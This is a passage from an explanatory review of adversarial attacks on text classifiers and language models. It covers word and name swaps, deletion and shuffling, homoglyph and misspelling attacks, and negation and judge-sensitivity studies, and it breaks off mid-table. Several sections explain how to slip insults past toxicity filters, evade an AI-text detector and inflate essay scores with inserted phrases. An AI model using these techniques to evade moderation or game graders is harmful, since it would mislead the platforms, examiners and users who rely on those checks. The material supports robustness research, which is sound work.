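The search runs the model on each question at most 5 times the number of rounds times the number of alternatives. The limit is 160 runs for one round with 32 alternatives, and 7,680 for six rounds with 256. Each extra round moves the question further from the original. For example, two rounds of word swaps can turn "Who was the duke in the battle of Hastings?" into "Who was the duke in the expedition of Roger?"

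The Fort Caroline question shows why such an edit can succeed. Replacing the fort with Robert Oppenheimer left the words "was renamed to after the Spanish attack" unchanged. The passage mentions one Spanish attack and one renaming, so a model can find "San Mateo" from those words without using the name of what was renamed.

Name swaps succeeded on 34 percent of questions with 160 runs and 54.7 percent with 7,680, well below the rates for word swaps (above 60 percent, rising to 95). Names held back for a separate test worked almost as well, at 51.7 percent. On NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, name swaps fooled a smaller BERT on 37.3 percent of questions.

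Welbl and colleagues also tried replacing the question with others from the dataset instead of editing it. This rarely worked. In one successful case, the model answered "What religion were the Normans?" with "Catholic orthodoxy" at a probability of 0.78. For the same passage, it gave the same answer to "IP and AM are most commonly defined by what type of proof system?" at a probability of 0.84.

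### How many of the attacks were valid?

Welbl and colleagues inspected 100 successful name swaps, as well as the 100 word swaps of which only 51 were valid. All 200 swaps came from searches with the 7,680-run budget.

| Judgement | Word swaps | Name swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Valid: a well-formed question with a different answer or none | 51% | 84% |
| Syntax error | 10% | 6% |
| Incoherent meaning | 24% | 5% |
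| Same correct answer as before | 15% | 5% |

In the last row, the model was right to keep its answer. For example, the attack changed "annual carriage fees" to "every year carriage fees", and the model still answered £30m. Incoherent questions, such as "Who built the monks?", are harder to classify. A model that can mark questions as unanswerable arguably should mark these that way. If so, 75 percent of the word swaps and 89 percent of the name swaps exposed a real fault.

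The judges were also fairly generous. They accepted "What percentage of Victorians are Girlish?" as valid, although few people would ask it.

Most of the apparent difference between the two attacks disappears after the audit. If word swaps succeeded on 95 percent of questions and 51 percent of those successes were valid, the search found a valid attack for about 48 percent of questions. The same calculation for name swaps gives about 46 percent. Both estimates are rough, and they probably understate the weakness because the search stopped at its first success, when a better-formed question might also have worked.

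### Which questions were vulnerable?

The questions vulnerable to the attack were slightly longer than the rest, averaging 12.3 tokens compared with 11.1. The model also answered them less accurately, with an exact-match score of 56.4 percent, compared with 73.0 percent on the whole test set. This comparison exaggerates the gap because the whole set includes questions that the model correctly marked as unanswerable, which the attack skipped.

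"What" questions made up 56.4 percent of the questions on which the attack failed and 42.1 percent of those on which it succeeded. Welbl and colleagues suggest that this may be because a "where" question calls for a place, so if the passage mentions only one place, the model can ignore the rest of the question. A "what" question gives no such hint. This explanation only partly fits the Fort Caroline case, which is also a "what" question. Questions containing the names of countries and other political places were especially vulnerable, perhaps because word embeddings place such names close together.

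Name swaps fooled RoBERTa, a 2019 model with the same basic design as BERT and better training, on 34.5 percent of questions, compared with 54.7 percent for BERT. On the questions where RoBERTa was vulnerable, a separate search for edits that fooled BERT succeeded 90.7 percent of the time. Only 17.5 percent of the edits found with RoBERTa also fooled BERT, which suggests that the models were more likely to be vulnerable on the same questions than to the same edits.

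### Why "unanswerable" makes this resemble classification

A reading comprehension model normally selects a stretch of the passage as its answer, so the possible answers differ for every passage. A question about Robert Oppenheimer has no right answer in a passage about a fort, and if the model has to select something, it is hard to say what it should select.

If the model can answer "unanswerable", every altered question that the passage doesn't answer has a correct label. The attack then meets the conditions for undersensitivity in a classifier, because the correct label changes from "San Mateo" to "unanswerable" while the prediction remains "San Mateo". The option also lets the model shift probability from the old answer to "unanswerable".

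Welbl and colleagues also ran the small-budget name attack on SQuAD1.1, an earlier version of the dataset without unanswerable questions. It succeeded on 70 percent of questions, about twice the 34 percent on SQuAD2.0. They attribute the lower rate on SQuAD2.0 to the unanswerable questions in its training data. Part of the difference may come from the model having the extra option of labeling a question unanswerable, and they caution that the SQuAD1.1 result is difficult to interpret.

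These success rates are for BERT, which is no longer considered a strong reading model, so we need separate evidence to tell whether current language models have the same weakness. Most of that evidence comes from tests that apply a fixed set of edits instead of searching for edits that succeed.

### Do current models notice a negation?

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, checked whether the outputs for pairs of related texts followed a rule, such as "an antonym should change the answer", so they didn't need a correct label for each text. They applied 36 rules to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, on tasks that included sentiment analysis and natural language inference.

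The answer failed to change in 27 percent of tests with antonyms and 27 percent of those with an added negation. Synonyms wrongly changed the answer in 19 percent of tests. But the researchers read 967 of the recorded failures, across all the rules, and only 62 percent were genuine. The most common problem was an edit that changed the text too much or too little for its rule. The 27 percent figures therefore probably overstate the weakness, and all three models are old.

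*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, the study of negated questions mentioned earlier, covers more recent models. Its 105,048 examples were made by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into questions from six existing tests, two of which use images. It counts only cases where the model answered the original question correctly. If the model then gives the same answer, such as "Madrid", to the negated question, that answer is plainly wrong, so these results depend less on doubtful labels than those of Cho and colleagues.

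| Model | Answer changed under negation |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62.6% |

Larger versions of Gemma did better, and the largest did slightly better than both commercial models, neither of which is among the strongest models of late 2026. Results varied widely by test. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in 73.7 percent of cases on one set of image questions and 34.9 percent on a set of logic puzzles. People seldom ask questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?", so these rates may not apply to a negation in an ordinary review.

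The models kept the same answer more often when they were more confident in the original one. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, models were less confident in their original answers to the vulnerable questions. Their stricter test may explain the difference, since high initial confidence helps an attack that only has to leave the answer unchanged.

The study also examined the internal processing of four of the open models and found that the negation does affect it. Attention heads, the components that control which earlier words the network draws on, attend less to the words that lead to the original answer ("Spain"). Other components promote a favoured answer of the same type, such as "Paris". In one attention head of Gemma 3 12B, attention to the answer-bearing words fell from 36.3 to 8.6 percent when the model changed its answer, but only from 38.1 to 17.2 percent when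 it repeated its answer.

Failures therefore seem to come from too weak a response to the negation, at least in these models. In cases where Gemma had repeated its answer, doubling the negation's effect on selected neurons reduced the repetition rate to 58.6 percent. Models also failed more often when their most likely replacement was the answer they had to avoid.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that LLMs' accuracy on questions with identical meanings differed greatly depending on whether the negation was a prefix, as in "unlikely", or the word "not".

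### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models a task with two labels, "agree" and "disagree". Each of 14 moral dilemmas came with a proposal that someone either should or should not take a particular action. Neither answer is correct in itself, but a model that agrees with one proposal should disagree with its opposite, so over many trials the two rates of agreement should add up to about 100 percent.

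| Models | Agree with "should" | Agree with "should not" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models, with 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed equally rarely with both versions, as if the word "not" were absent. The commercial models looked much more coherent, and the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 scored within about one percentage point of 100%.

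Averages can hide larger failures, however. One dilemma concerns a poor repairman who could rob a store to pay for his daughter's surgery. The US models agreed 40 percent of the time that he should rob it, and 2 percent of the time that he should not. The prompt may have contributed, because it didn't explain what "agree" referred to. A "disagree" answer to "should not rob the store" may express disapproval of the robbery. The models also had to choose before giving their reasons. Human coders found that the reasoning contradicted the stated choice in 13 percent of 198 sampled responses, and in 32 percent of those from small open models.

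### Do language models notice small changes when they judge text?

Researchers now often use a language model as a judge, for example to decide whether two texts mean the same thing or whether an answer breaks a rule. If changing a decisive word doesn't change the model's verdict, the model is undersensitive in the same way a classifier can be.

In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to score the similarity of two documents from 0 to 100. The documents were identical except for one sentence, in which software had inserted "not", replaced a name, or swapped "and" and "or". All seven models lowered the score most for negation and least for the and/or swap. For a single sentence and its negation, the average score ranged from 18 with GPT-4o to 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

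The difference between models grew with document length. When the documents had 15 to 19 sentences and one contained a negation, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 percent of the pairs at 90 or more, while GPT-4o did so for 16 percent. This doesn't necessarily make the newer model worse, because two long documents that differ in one sentence are very similar, and Aksoy and colleagues do not say which scores are right. But anyone using GPT-5.6 Sol who treats a score of 90 or more as proof that the meaning is unchanged would miss almost every negation in documents this long.

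The failure was clearer under stricter instructions, which reserved the top level for documents that are "completely equivalent". Gemma 4 still put 75 percent of the and/or swaps there. Some of those swaps may have made little practical difference, but in a contract, changing "and" to "or" can change who owes what.

Surrounding changes can also obscure how much a single word alters the meaning. In an example from *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), an edit replaced "often mistake" with "always mistake". A DeepSeek model rejected the edit when it was the only change. When the same edit was part of a broader rewrite, the model identified it but classed it as minor and approved the text. The model rejected the rewrite when it was given a checklist.

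Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, altered 16 records of AI agents at work so that each one broke a rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of the 16 violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. With so few records, the difference of three could easily be due to chance.

Language models can easily detect some small edits. In *C2-Faith* (2026), which planted errors in mathematical reasoning, they detected 93.1 percent of 130 changed numbers and 94.9 percent of 117 changed operators, such as "subtract 19x" in place of "add 19x". A changed number usually conflicts with the step before it, so a model can find it by comparing the two. A reversed opinion in a review may not conflict with anything nearby, which would make it harder to detect.

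Missing a change in meaning is not always an error. In *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), judges accepted between 52 and 88 percent of texts in which the researchers had changed a minor fact, but they were following instructions to tolerate minor changes of meaning.

### Changed names and premises against memory

Large language models have learned far more facts about the world than BERT did, so they may also ignore an edit because it contradicts what they learned. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) tested this on models that mark answers against a supplied reference answer. The researchers replaced the reference with a different name, so that an answer matching the new name should be marked correct. All the models, including GPT-4o, became substantially less accurate and often rejected answers that matched the new reference. Accuracy generally fell more with random names than with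 plausible ones. In one example, the reference for a question about the best goalkeeper named someone who was not a footballer.

A judge that rejects such an answer is factually correct but gives the wrong label for its task. Whether the rejection counts as a failure depends on the instructions, so the correct label must be based on the task as well as the text.

*MemoReason* (2026) changed the names throughout a document and asked questions that required reasoning about it. When the right answer changed with the names, every model did worse than on the original document. On questions that required an inference, the significant drops were around 10 percent. Lower accuracy does not prove that the models gave the old answers, since unfamiliar names could also make the reasoning harder. But when the names changed and the right answer did not, the results ranged from a drop of 6 points to a gain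 of 1.5, so unfamiliar names alone probably do not explain the whole effect.

Familiar puzzles with an altered premise show more directly how models rely on memory. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) rewrote riddles to remove the trick, so that the literal answer became correct. Nine models still treated 49.7 percent of the altered riddles as trick questions, compared with 82.7 percent of the genuine ones, so they were only partly sensitive to the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually switched to a literal reading, but each of the other eight treated the altered riddles as trick questions more than a third of the time.

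*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) similarly altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a contestant chooses one of three doors and does better by switching after the host opens another. Switching is the wrong choice in the altered version, but several models still recommended it.

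## What do classifiers do with heavily distorted text?

Changing "install" to "uninstall" leaves a sentence that people can still read and label. Heavier distortion can produce two opposite failures, shown in the bottom row of the earlier table. If deletion or shuffling destroys the meaning, a classifier may keep its old label and confidence. If someone respells most of the words, people may still read the text easily while the classifier mislabels it.

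### Cutting a question down to one word

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested how much of a text they could delete before a model changed its answer. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Score each word much as TextFooler does, by how far the probability of the model's prediction drops when the word is missing.
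2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on what remains. If the prediction is the same, return to step 1 with the shorter text.
4. When a deletion changes the prediction, stop and keep the last version that did not.

Input reduction deletes the least important words, whereas TextFooler edits the most important ones. Feng and colleagues estimated each word's importance from the gradient, which picked the same words as deleting each one in turn. To find the shortest possible remaining text, they added a beam search that considered up to five of the least important words at each step.

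In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV gave Tesla money for a lighting system, and Tesla spent it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model gave the right answer with a confidence of 0.78. When input reduction cut the question to the single word "did", the model gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91.

Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on SQuAD questions, SNLI hypotheses and questions about images (VQA), and gave crowdworkers either the full or the shortened texts. The table shows the crowdworkers' F1 scores on SQuAD and their percentages of correct answers on SNLI and VQA.

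| Task | Average words left | People, full text | People, shortened text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.3 | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.4 | 27.7 |
| SNLI, neutral | 1.5 (all labels) | 55.4 | 52.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 1.5 (all labels) | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| VQA | 2.3 | 76.1 | 40.6 |

The models' accuracy stayed the same because the procedure keeps the prediction unchanged. Crowdworkers had no clear preference between the reduced texts and texts cut to the same length by random deletion.

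Feng and colleagues conclude that the shortened texts do not support any label. That is slightly too strong for SNLI, where people's accuracy still averaged 47 percent across the three labels, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But the models' answers were often hard to defend. In one case, the premise described a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis was shortened to "dancing". The model still predicted contradiction with a confidence of 0.71, although that one word supports entailment if it supports any label.

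The fault can appear long before the input is reduced to a single word. In another passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. The procedure's first deletion from the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" was the word "Broncos". The question no longer identified the team, but the model remained about 90 percent confident in Stanford. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since models are trained to give high probabilities on real examples but never to lower them on fragments.

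### Keeping the words and losing the order

Shuffling keeps every word but destroys the grammar. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of one NLI hypothesis alphabetically, which turned "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" into "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa predicted entailment for both versions, with a probability of 0.99 for the original and 0.97 for the sorted one.

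They built nine edits of this kind. Some reorder the words, including a random shuffle that keeps no two neighbouring words together. Others use the gradient to find the less important half of the words and delete or replace them. Depending on the edit, crowdworkers judged 80 to 100 percent of the results incomprehensible, compared with 8 percent of untouched sentences. The table shows how often RoBERTa kept its original prediction.

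| Edit | MultiNLI | SNLI | Duplicate questions | Film sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 79.4% | 81.1% | 88.4% | 84.8% |
| Less important half deleted | 69.4% | 72.7% | 80.4% | 82.5% |
| Less important half replaced at random | 63.0% | 51.9% | 69.9% | 78.1% |
| Expected from guessing | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

RoBERTa's average confidence across all nine edits was 95 percent on MultiNLI and 99 percent on sentiment. Ten other models kept between 67 and 76 percent of their MultiNLI predictions, and the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa did slightly worse than the smaller ones.

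Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *UnNatural Language Inference*, shuffled both the premise and the hypothesis of each pair 100 times, so that no word kept its original position. RoBERTa labeled at least one of the 100 versions correctly for 98.7 percent of MultiNLI pairs, but a model guessing among the three labels would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries. A better measure is the share of shuffled versions labeled correctly when the model had also classified the original correctly. That share was 70.7 percent for RoBERTa, 72.6 percent for a RoBERTa model trained on Chinese, and 84.2 percent for InferSent, an older and less accurate network.

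Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, compared six two-label tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. They used only texts that the models had classified correctly, with equal numbers from each label, and shuffled one sentence in each. A model that gave every shuffled text the same label would therefore score 50 percent. These are the averages for BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT:

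| Task | Correct predictions kept |
|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% |
| Does one text entail the other? (RTE) | 75.7% |
| Are two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83.2% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 83.9% |
| Is the review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% |
| Does the passage answer the question? (QNLI) | 89.4% |

On the last five tasks, confidence fell by only about two percentage points. The grammar task shows that these networks can learn to detect a shuffled sentence when the labels require it, but the other tasks provided little training signal for doing so.

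"Not a duplicate" is a reasonable answer for a scrambled question, so some of the unchanged answers may be defensible. But even if the models kept every such answer, a score of 83.2 percent means that they also kept at least 66 percent of their "duplicate" answers. Pham and colleagues also swapped just two nouns, turning "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" After such swaps, the models kept 86.9 percent of their answers about duplicates.

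### Why the labels survive

Models can do well on many of these tests by recognising words. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) cites earlier findings that classifiers can label SNLI and MultiNLI pairs well above chance without seeing the premise, partly because negation words in the hypothesis signal contradiction. Word overlap between the premise and hypothesis signals entailment, and shuffling removes neither cue. ANLI has fewer such cues because its writers tried to fool strong models. When the ANLI pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly were shuffled, it gave the correct label to only 39 to 48 percent of them.

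Gupta and colleagues tested this explanation by training models only on shuffled text. On ordinary film reviews, a model trained this way reached 92.0 percent accuracy, compared with 94.0 percent after normal training. On MultiNLI, a model trained on shuffled text reached about 97 percent of the usual accuracy.

Classifiers sometimes keep the same label because the distorted text keeps its meaning. One of Pham and colleagues' shuffled reviews read "the film thrilling performances are 's", and a RoBERTa classifier still called it positive, as most readers would. Gupta and colleagues asked people whether sentences made sense, not whether they could tell praise from complaint. Their deletions are stronger evidence that a label can stay the same when the meaning is lost. One reduced a negative review to "a–n won do to franchise", which RoBERTa labelled negative with 99.96 percent confidence.

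People find shuffled NLI pairs hard to label, but not always impossible. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 of them to two experts, who labelled 58 and 38 percent correctly. The sample included only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so the comparison exaggerates the model's advantage. Gupta and colleagues' crowdworkers labelled 35 percent of edited texts correctly, compared with 77 percent of the originals, but the 35 percent figure combines all nine edits, including one that reduced a text to a single word. Language also matters, because Hungarian, Japanese and Latin allow much freer word order than English, as *Computation Mechanism Behind LLM Position Generalization* (2025) points out.

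### Shuffled essays and magic words

Unlike a shuffled hypothesis, a shuffled essay has a fairly clear correct output, which is a lower score than the original. Singla and colleagues tested three scoring models on school students' essays. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10 percent on average for one model, SkipFlow, and by 2 and 3 percent for the other two. About half of the scores that changed went up. Shuffling the words gave similar results.

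In one example, an essay was cut to the 40 percent of its words that contributed most to its score, and those words were put in random order. The three models gave the result 26, 15 and 5 marks out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the original essay.

The same models were oversensitive to a few added words. Inserting "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scale. Inserting "grandkids auditory auditory" lowered the scores of 97 percent of essays on another question. Three-word insertions designed to raise scores did so for 41 to 100 percent of essays, depending on the model and the question. Students could share such phrases, since the same phrase works on many essays.

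Singla and colleagues traced the cause with integrated gradients, a method that divides a score among the words in the text. The shares depended almost entirely on which words appeared and hardly at all on their order or context. This explains both failures. A model that adds up the effects of individual words gives the same score when they are reordered, but its score changes sharply when a word with a large effect is added, even an irrelevant one. Contrary to a common complaint about these systems, obscure vocabulary did not raise scores; "legerdemain" lowered them, while "celebration" raised them.

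Two experienced raters compared the original and altered essays. They agreed completely that the shortened and shuffled essays should lose marks, and often said they could not understand them. They recommended a small deduction for the essays with inserted words, so a large score increase was wrong in both direction and size.

### Text that people can read and models cannot

Internet users have long written "n00b" for "noob" or "!d10t" for "idiot", a style known as leetspeak, and some do it to get insults past filters. Eger, Şahin and colleagues automated a similar trick in *Text Processing Like Humans Do* (2019). Their program, VIPER, gives each character a chosen probability of being replaced with one that looks like it. The mildest version only adds accents, as in "Mř. Ĉôffêê iŝ â přôfêssoř". Harsher versions use the many variants of each letter in Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters,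 or any character with a similar shape.

Six people tried to write out the original sentences. With the accents, they restored 75 percent of sentences perfectly, about the same as the 72.5 percent they copied perfectly from clean text. The next table compares their results with the software's, in order of distortion. The software results are for the Unicode variants.

| Characters replaced | Reader or system | Result |
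|---|---|---|
| 10% | Pronunciation model | Loses 40% of its performance on clean text |
| 10% | Toxic-comment classifier | Gives 24% of toxic comments a lower toxicity score |
| 40% | Three programs that tag parts of speech | Fall below 60% of their performance on clean text |
| 80% | People | Recover at least 93% of characters, even with the harshest version |
| 90% | Toxic-comment classifier | Loses 30% of its performance on clean text |

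The people were copying text and the programs were labelling it, so their scores are not directly comparable. Still, someone who can restore 93 percent of the characters can usually tell whether a comment is an insult. The toxic-comment classifier looks fairly robust in the last row partly because of how Eger and colleagues scored it. On their measure, a classifier that learns nothing gets 0.5 out of 1, so even if distortion made a perfect classifier useless, its score would fall only by half.

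The effect also depends on which characters change. In one comment, putting accents on a few letters, including some in a slur, cut the toxicity score from 3.29 to 0.11. In another, an accent on the word "he" made almost no difference. VIPER chooses characters at random, so an attacker who altered only the offensive words could probably lower the score more with less distortion.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, searched for the most damaging typing errors. They changed only the inner letters of words with at least four letters, because people can usually read a word if its first and last letters are in place. BERT's accuracy on film reviews fell from 90.3 percent to 45.8 percent with one altered character and to 24.6 percent with two. People recognized the original sentiment in 48 of 50 altered reviews that had fooled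 a model, and in 49 of 50 unaltered reviews.

BERT lost more accuracy than a simpler network with a fixed word list, whose accuracy fell from 79.2 to 40.2 percent when two characters were altered. The simpler network replaces every word not on its list with the same marker, so most misspellings of a word have the same effect. BERT splits each misspelling into different fragments, so an attacker can keep trying misspellings until one works.

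Pruthi and colleagues also tested a program that guesses the intended words on reviews in which they had misspelled nearly every longer word. It got only 6.9 percent of words wrong. Running a version of this program on text before BERT classified it raised BERT's accuracy under the lighter, two-character attack from 24.6 to 68.0 percent. The distorted text therefore still contained the information needed to read it, and software of the time could recover much of that information.

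### What is the right answer to nonsense?

For readable text, the goal is clear: the model should give the label that a reader would. Meaningless text is harder. The objection from Welbl and colleagues, that the right behaviour on such text is unclear, has some basis, because researchers who run these tests disagree about the ideal output:

- Gupta and colleagues regard the correct label as undefined. With N labels, they want the model to choose at random, with a confidence close to 1/N.
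- Sinha and colleagues describe one sensible model that calls every shuffled NLI pair neutral, because a string that is neither true nor false entails nothing. Another would give all three labels equal probability.
- Pham and colleagues want the model to reject the text, using a label such as "not a duplicate" if it has no better option.

Gupta and colleagues rule out the label "neutral" for a shuffled hypothesis. They argue that "neutral" applies to sentences unrelated to the premise, and that a shuffled hypothesis is not a sentence.

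None of these proposals allows a model to remain 95 percent confident in the original text's label. This answers part of the objection, since people can recognise a bad response without agreeing on the best one. The argument is weaker for the shuffled film reviews, where the original label is often still right.

The objection is stronger when a test measures only labels. If a classifier without a "none" option labels all nonsense "negative", then every meaningless text made from a negative review keeps its old label, without this being a fault in the model. A high rate of unchanged labels across all classes is evidence of a fault, as is high confidence on meaningless text, but a single unchanged label is not.

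A classifier has to output a label even when it is uncertain, as an experiment by Sinha and colleagues illustrates. They trained RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible about shuffled pairs. Its accuracy on ordinary MultiNLI text did not suffer, but the share of pairs for which it labelled at least one of 100 shuffled versions correctly fell from 98 to 33 percent. Choosing at random would have produced at least one correct label for nearly every pair, so the lower figure suggests that the model gave almost all shuffled pairs the same label.

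The alternative is to let the model decline to classify a text. Gupta and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The first rejects any text on which an ordinary model's confidence falls below a threshold, and the second trains the model with an extra "invalid" label.

| | Accuracy on ordinary text | Meaningless text rejected |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, no option to decline | 87.3% | – |
| MultiNLI, confidence threshold | 83.4% | 58.0% |
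| MultiNLI, "invalid" label | 85.4% | 97.1% |
| Film sentiment, no option to decline | 94.0% | – |
| Film sentiment, confidence threshold | 90.4% | 35.8% |
| Film sentiment, "invalid" label | 92.8% | 96.4% |

The threshold fails because the model's confidence is nearly as high on nonsense as on real text. The extra label works far better, but it lowers accuracy by one or two points, and the training data included the kinds of nonsense used in the test. In *Towards preserving word order importance through Forced Invalidation*, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023) also trained models to mark shuffled text as invalid and found that this made them significantly more sensitive to word order.

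Singla and colleagues instead added a separate detector alongside the essay scorer. It uses GPT-2, an early language model, to measure how improbable the text is. For one essay question, it flagged every shuffled essay and 82.5 percent of those with substituted words, while passing 99.1 percent of normal essays. This is a good solution for exams because a person can mark the flagged essays.

Rejection works less well for moderation systems. A language model would also assign a low probability to an insult written with odd characters, so this kind of detector could group it with word salad. The platform would then have to publish both, block both or pay someone to read them.

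An option to decline can also make language models decline problems they could solve, as Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*. The models' reasoning and middle layers still contained the correct answers. The effect was stronger on harder problems and weaker in larger models.

### What has changed with current language models?

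Large language models mostly no longer struggle with scrambled spelling. *Word Form Matters* (2025) describes earlier tests in which GPT-4 and other advanced models accurately reconstructed words even when their letters were extremely scrambled.

*Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular language models recognise many look-alike characters and restore the intended ones. But a search found a variant of "7" that people read easily and most of the models did not recognise. Because the search kept only characters that the models had failed to identify, it shows that such failures exist but not that they are common.

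Smaller classifiers remain much easier to fool. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa detector of AI-written text by replacing letters with visually identical ones, such as a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic one. The detector caught every text before the swaps.

| Characters swapped | Texts that escaped detection |
|---|---|
| 5% | 13% |
| 10% | 32% |
| 20% | 41% |
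| 30% | 41% |

Current models can also extract much of the information from text whose words are in the wrong order. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), models had to extract the answers to competition mathematics problems from written reasoning. They scored between 62 and 90 percent when the words of the reasoning were shuffled, but only between 0 and 2.7 percent when random words replaced them. The high scores on shuffled text are not clearly a failure, because a jumbled solution may still contain the final number, and a person might find it too. The low scores on random words show that the models' tolerance of disorder is limited, since they still needed the right words.

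Word order affects a network's internal representation of a sentence. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how different models represent the same sentences. Two models scored 0.47 on its measure of similarity when both read the intact sentence, 0.44 when one read a paraphrase, and 0.22 when one read the words in scrambled order. Scrambling made little difference in the first layer and more in later ones. A model can therefore represent a shuffled sentence quite differently and still give it the same label.

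*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tested models on scrambled expressions that have only one conventional order. The models often explained the meaning plausibly but failed to restore the exact order, which people can often do. Inferring meaning from jumbled words helps a classifier when the text is still readable, but it risks mislabeling text when the label depends on word order.

The habit of answering without sufficient grounds has proved more persistent. Ismailov and Asanova's truncated programming problems may be an example, although the models may have recognised the exercises. Unanswerable questions give clearer evidence. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, fail on such questions, even though the benchmark accepts any reply that expresses doubt or points out a problem with the question. *Answering the Unanswerable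 Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that these models' reasoning often shows signs that they recognise the problem, but they answer anyway. Unlike most BERT-era classifiers, which had no way to decline, chat models can always reply that a question makes no sense.

These questions are readable, so they are only indirect evidence about garbled text. A direct test would have to account for another tendency of prompted models. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* notes that they often favour particular labels whatever the input, unless researchers adjust the scores to remove the preference. A model that favours "entailment" would keep that label on a shuffled pair even if it had extracted no information from the words.

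## How can researchers tell whether an edit kept the correct label?

Researchers assume that the edit in an oversensitivity attack kept the correct label and that the edit in an undersensitivity attack changed it. Chen and colleagues' earlier examples show that either assumption can be wrong. "Competition" is the wrong synonym for "race" in "the whole race of human kind", and changing great weather to bad weather left an entailment intact.

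Both mistakes inflate the attack's success rate, because the software counts a correct response from the classifier as a successful attack. In the hand checks described earlier, 82.5 percent of BODEGA's best-scoring edits were valid, as were 84 percent of Welbl and colleagues' name swaps and 51 percent of their word swaps.

Researchers can avoid some of these errors by choosing texts carefully. Chen and colleagues also attacked a model that classifies pairs of questions as duplicates or non-duplicates. They substituted antonyms only in duplicate pairs, because an antonym rarely makes two different questions mean the same thing. One edit changed "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" to "What's the sameness between analog and digital system?" The other question in the pair was still about the main difference, but BERT's confidence that the two were duplicates rose from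 92.2 to 97.6 percent.

### Label, meaning and notice

Most oversensitivity attacks are designed to preserve a text's meaning because this usually preserves its label, but not always. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but may change the correct label. More often, an edit changes the meaning without changing the label, as when a positive review is edited to praise a comedy instead of a thriller.

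An edit can keep the correct label and still be noticeable. TextFooler changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", which still reads as praise but hardly looks like something a reviewer would write. Whether this matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Morris and colleagues give the example of people who download an illegally shared PDF, who know the file was altered to get past a filter and don't mind as long as they can read it.

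| Attack | Correct label | Meaning | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversensitivity, to test a model | Must stay | May change | Does not matter |
| Oversensitivity, to get an insult past a filter | Must stay | The insult must survive | Rarely matters |
| Oversensitivity, to get a phishing email past a filter | Must stay | The false request must survive | Readers must not suspect anything |
| Undersensitivity, to test a model | Must change or lose its grounds | Nearly always changes | Does not matter |
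| Undersensitivity, to cheat an essay scorer | Must change or lose its grounds | Changes or disappears | Matters if a person also reads the essay |

### What software can check

The quickest check compares the embedding of the old word with that of the new one. Ordinary embeddings are bad for detecting antonyms because they reflect the contexts in which words appear. "Good" and "bad" both fit the gap in "The film was ___", so training gives them similar embeddings. La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021) warn in *The King is Naked* that this could be disastrous for sentiment analysis, where the two words call for opposite labels. TextFooler uses counter-fitted embeddings, which have been adjusted after training to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms farther apart.

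Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested how well counter-fitted embeddings separate good replacements from bad ones. They took words that TextFooler had changed in news stories and looked up their synonyms in WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. A score of 1 means that embedding similarity perfectly separates synonyms in the right sense from bad replacements, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

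| Other kind of replacement | Score |
|---|---|
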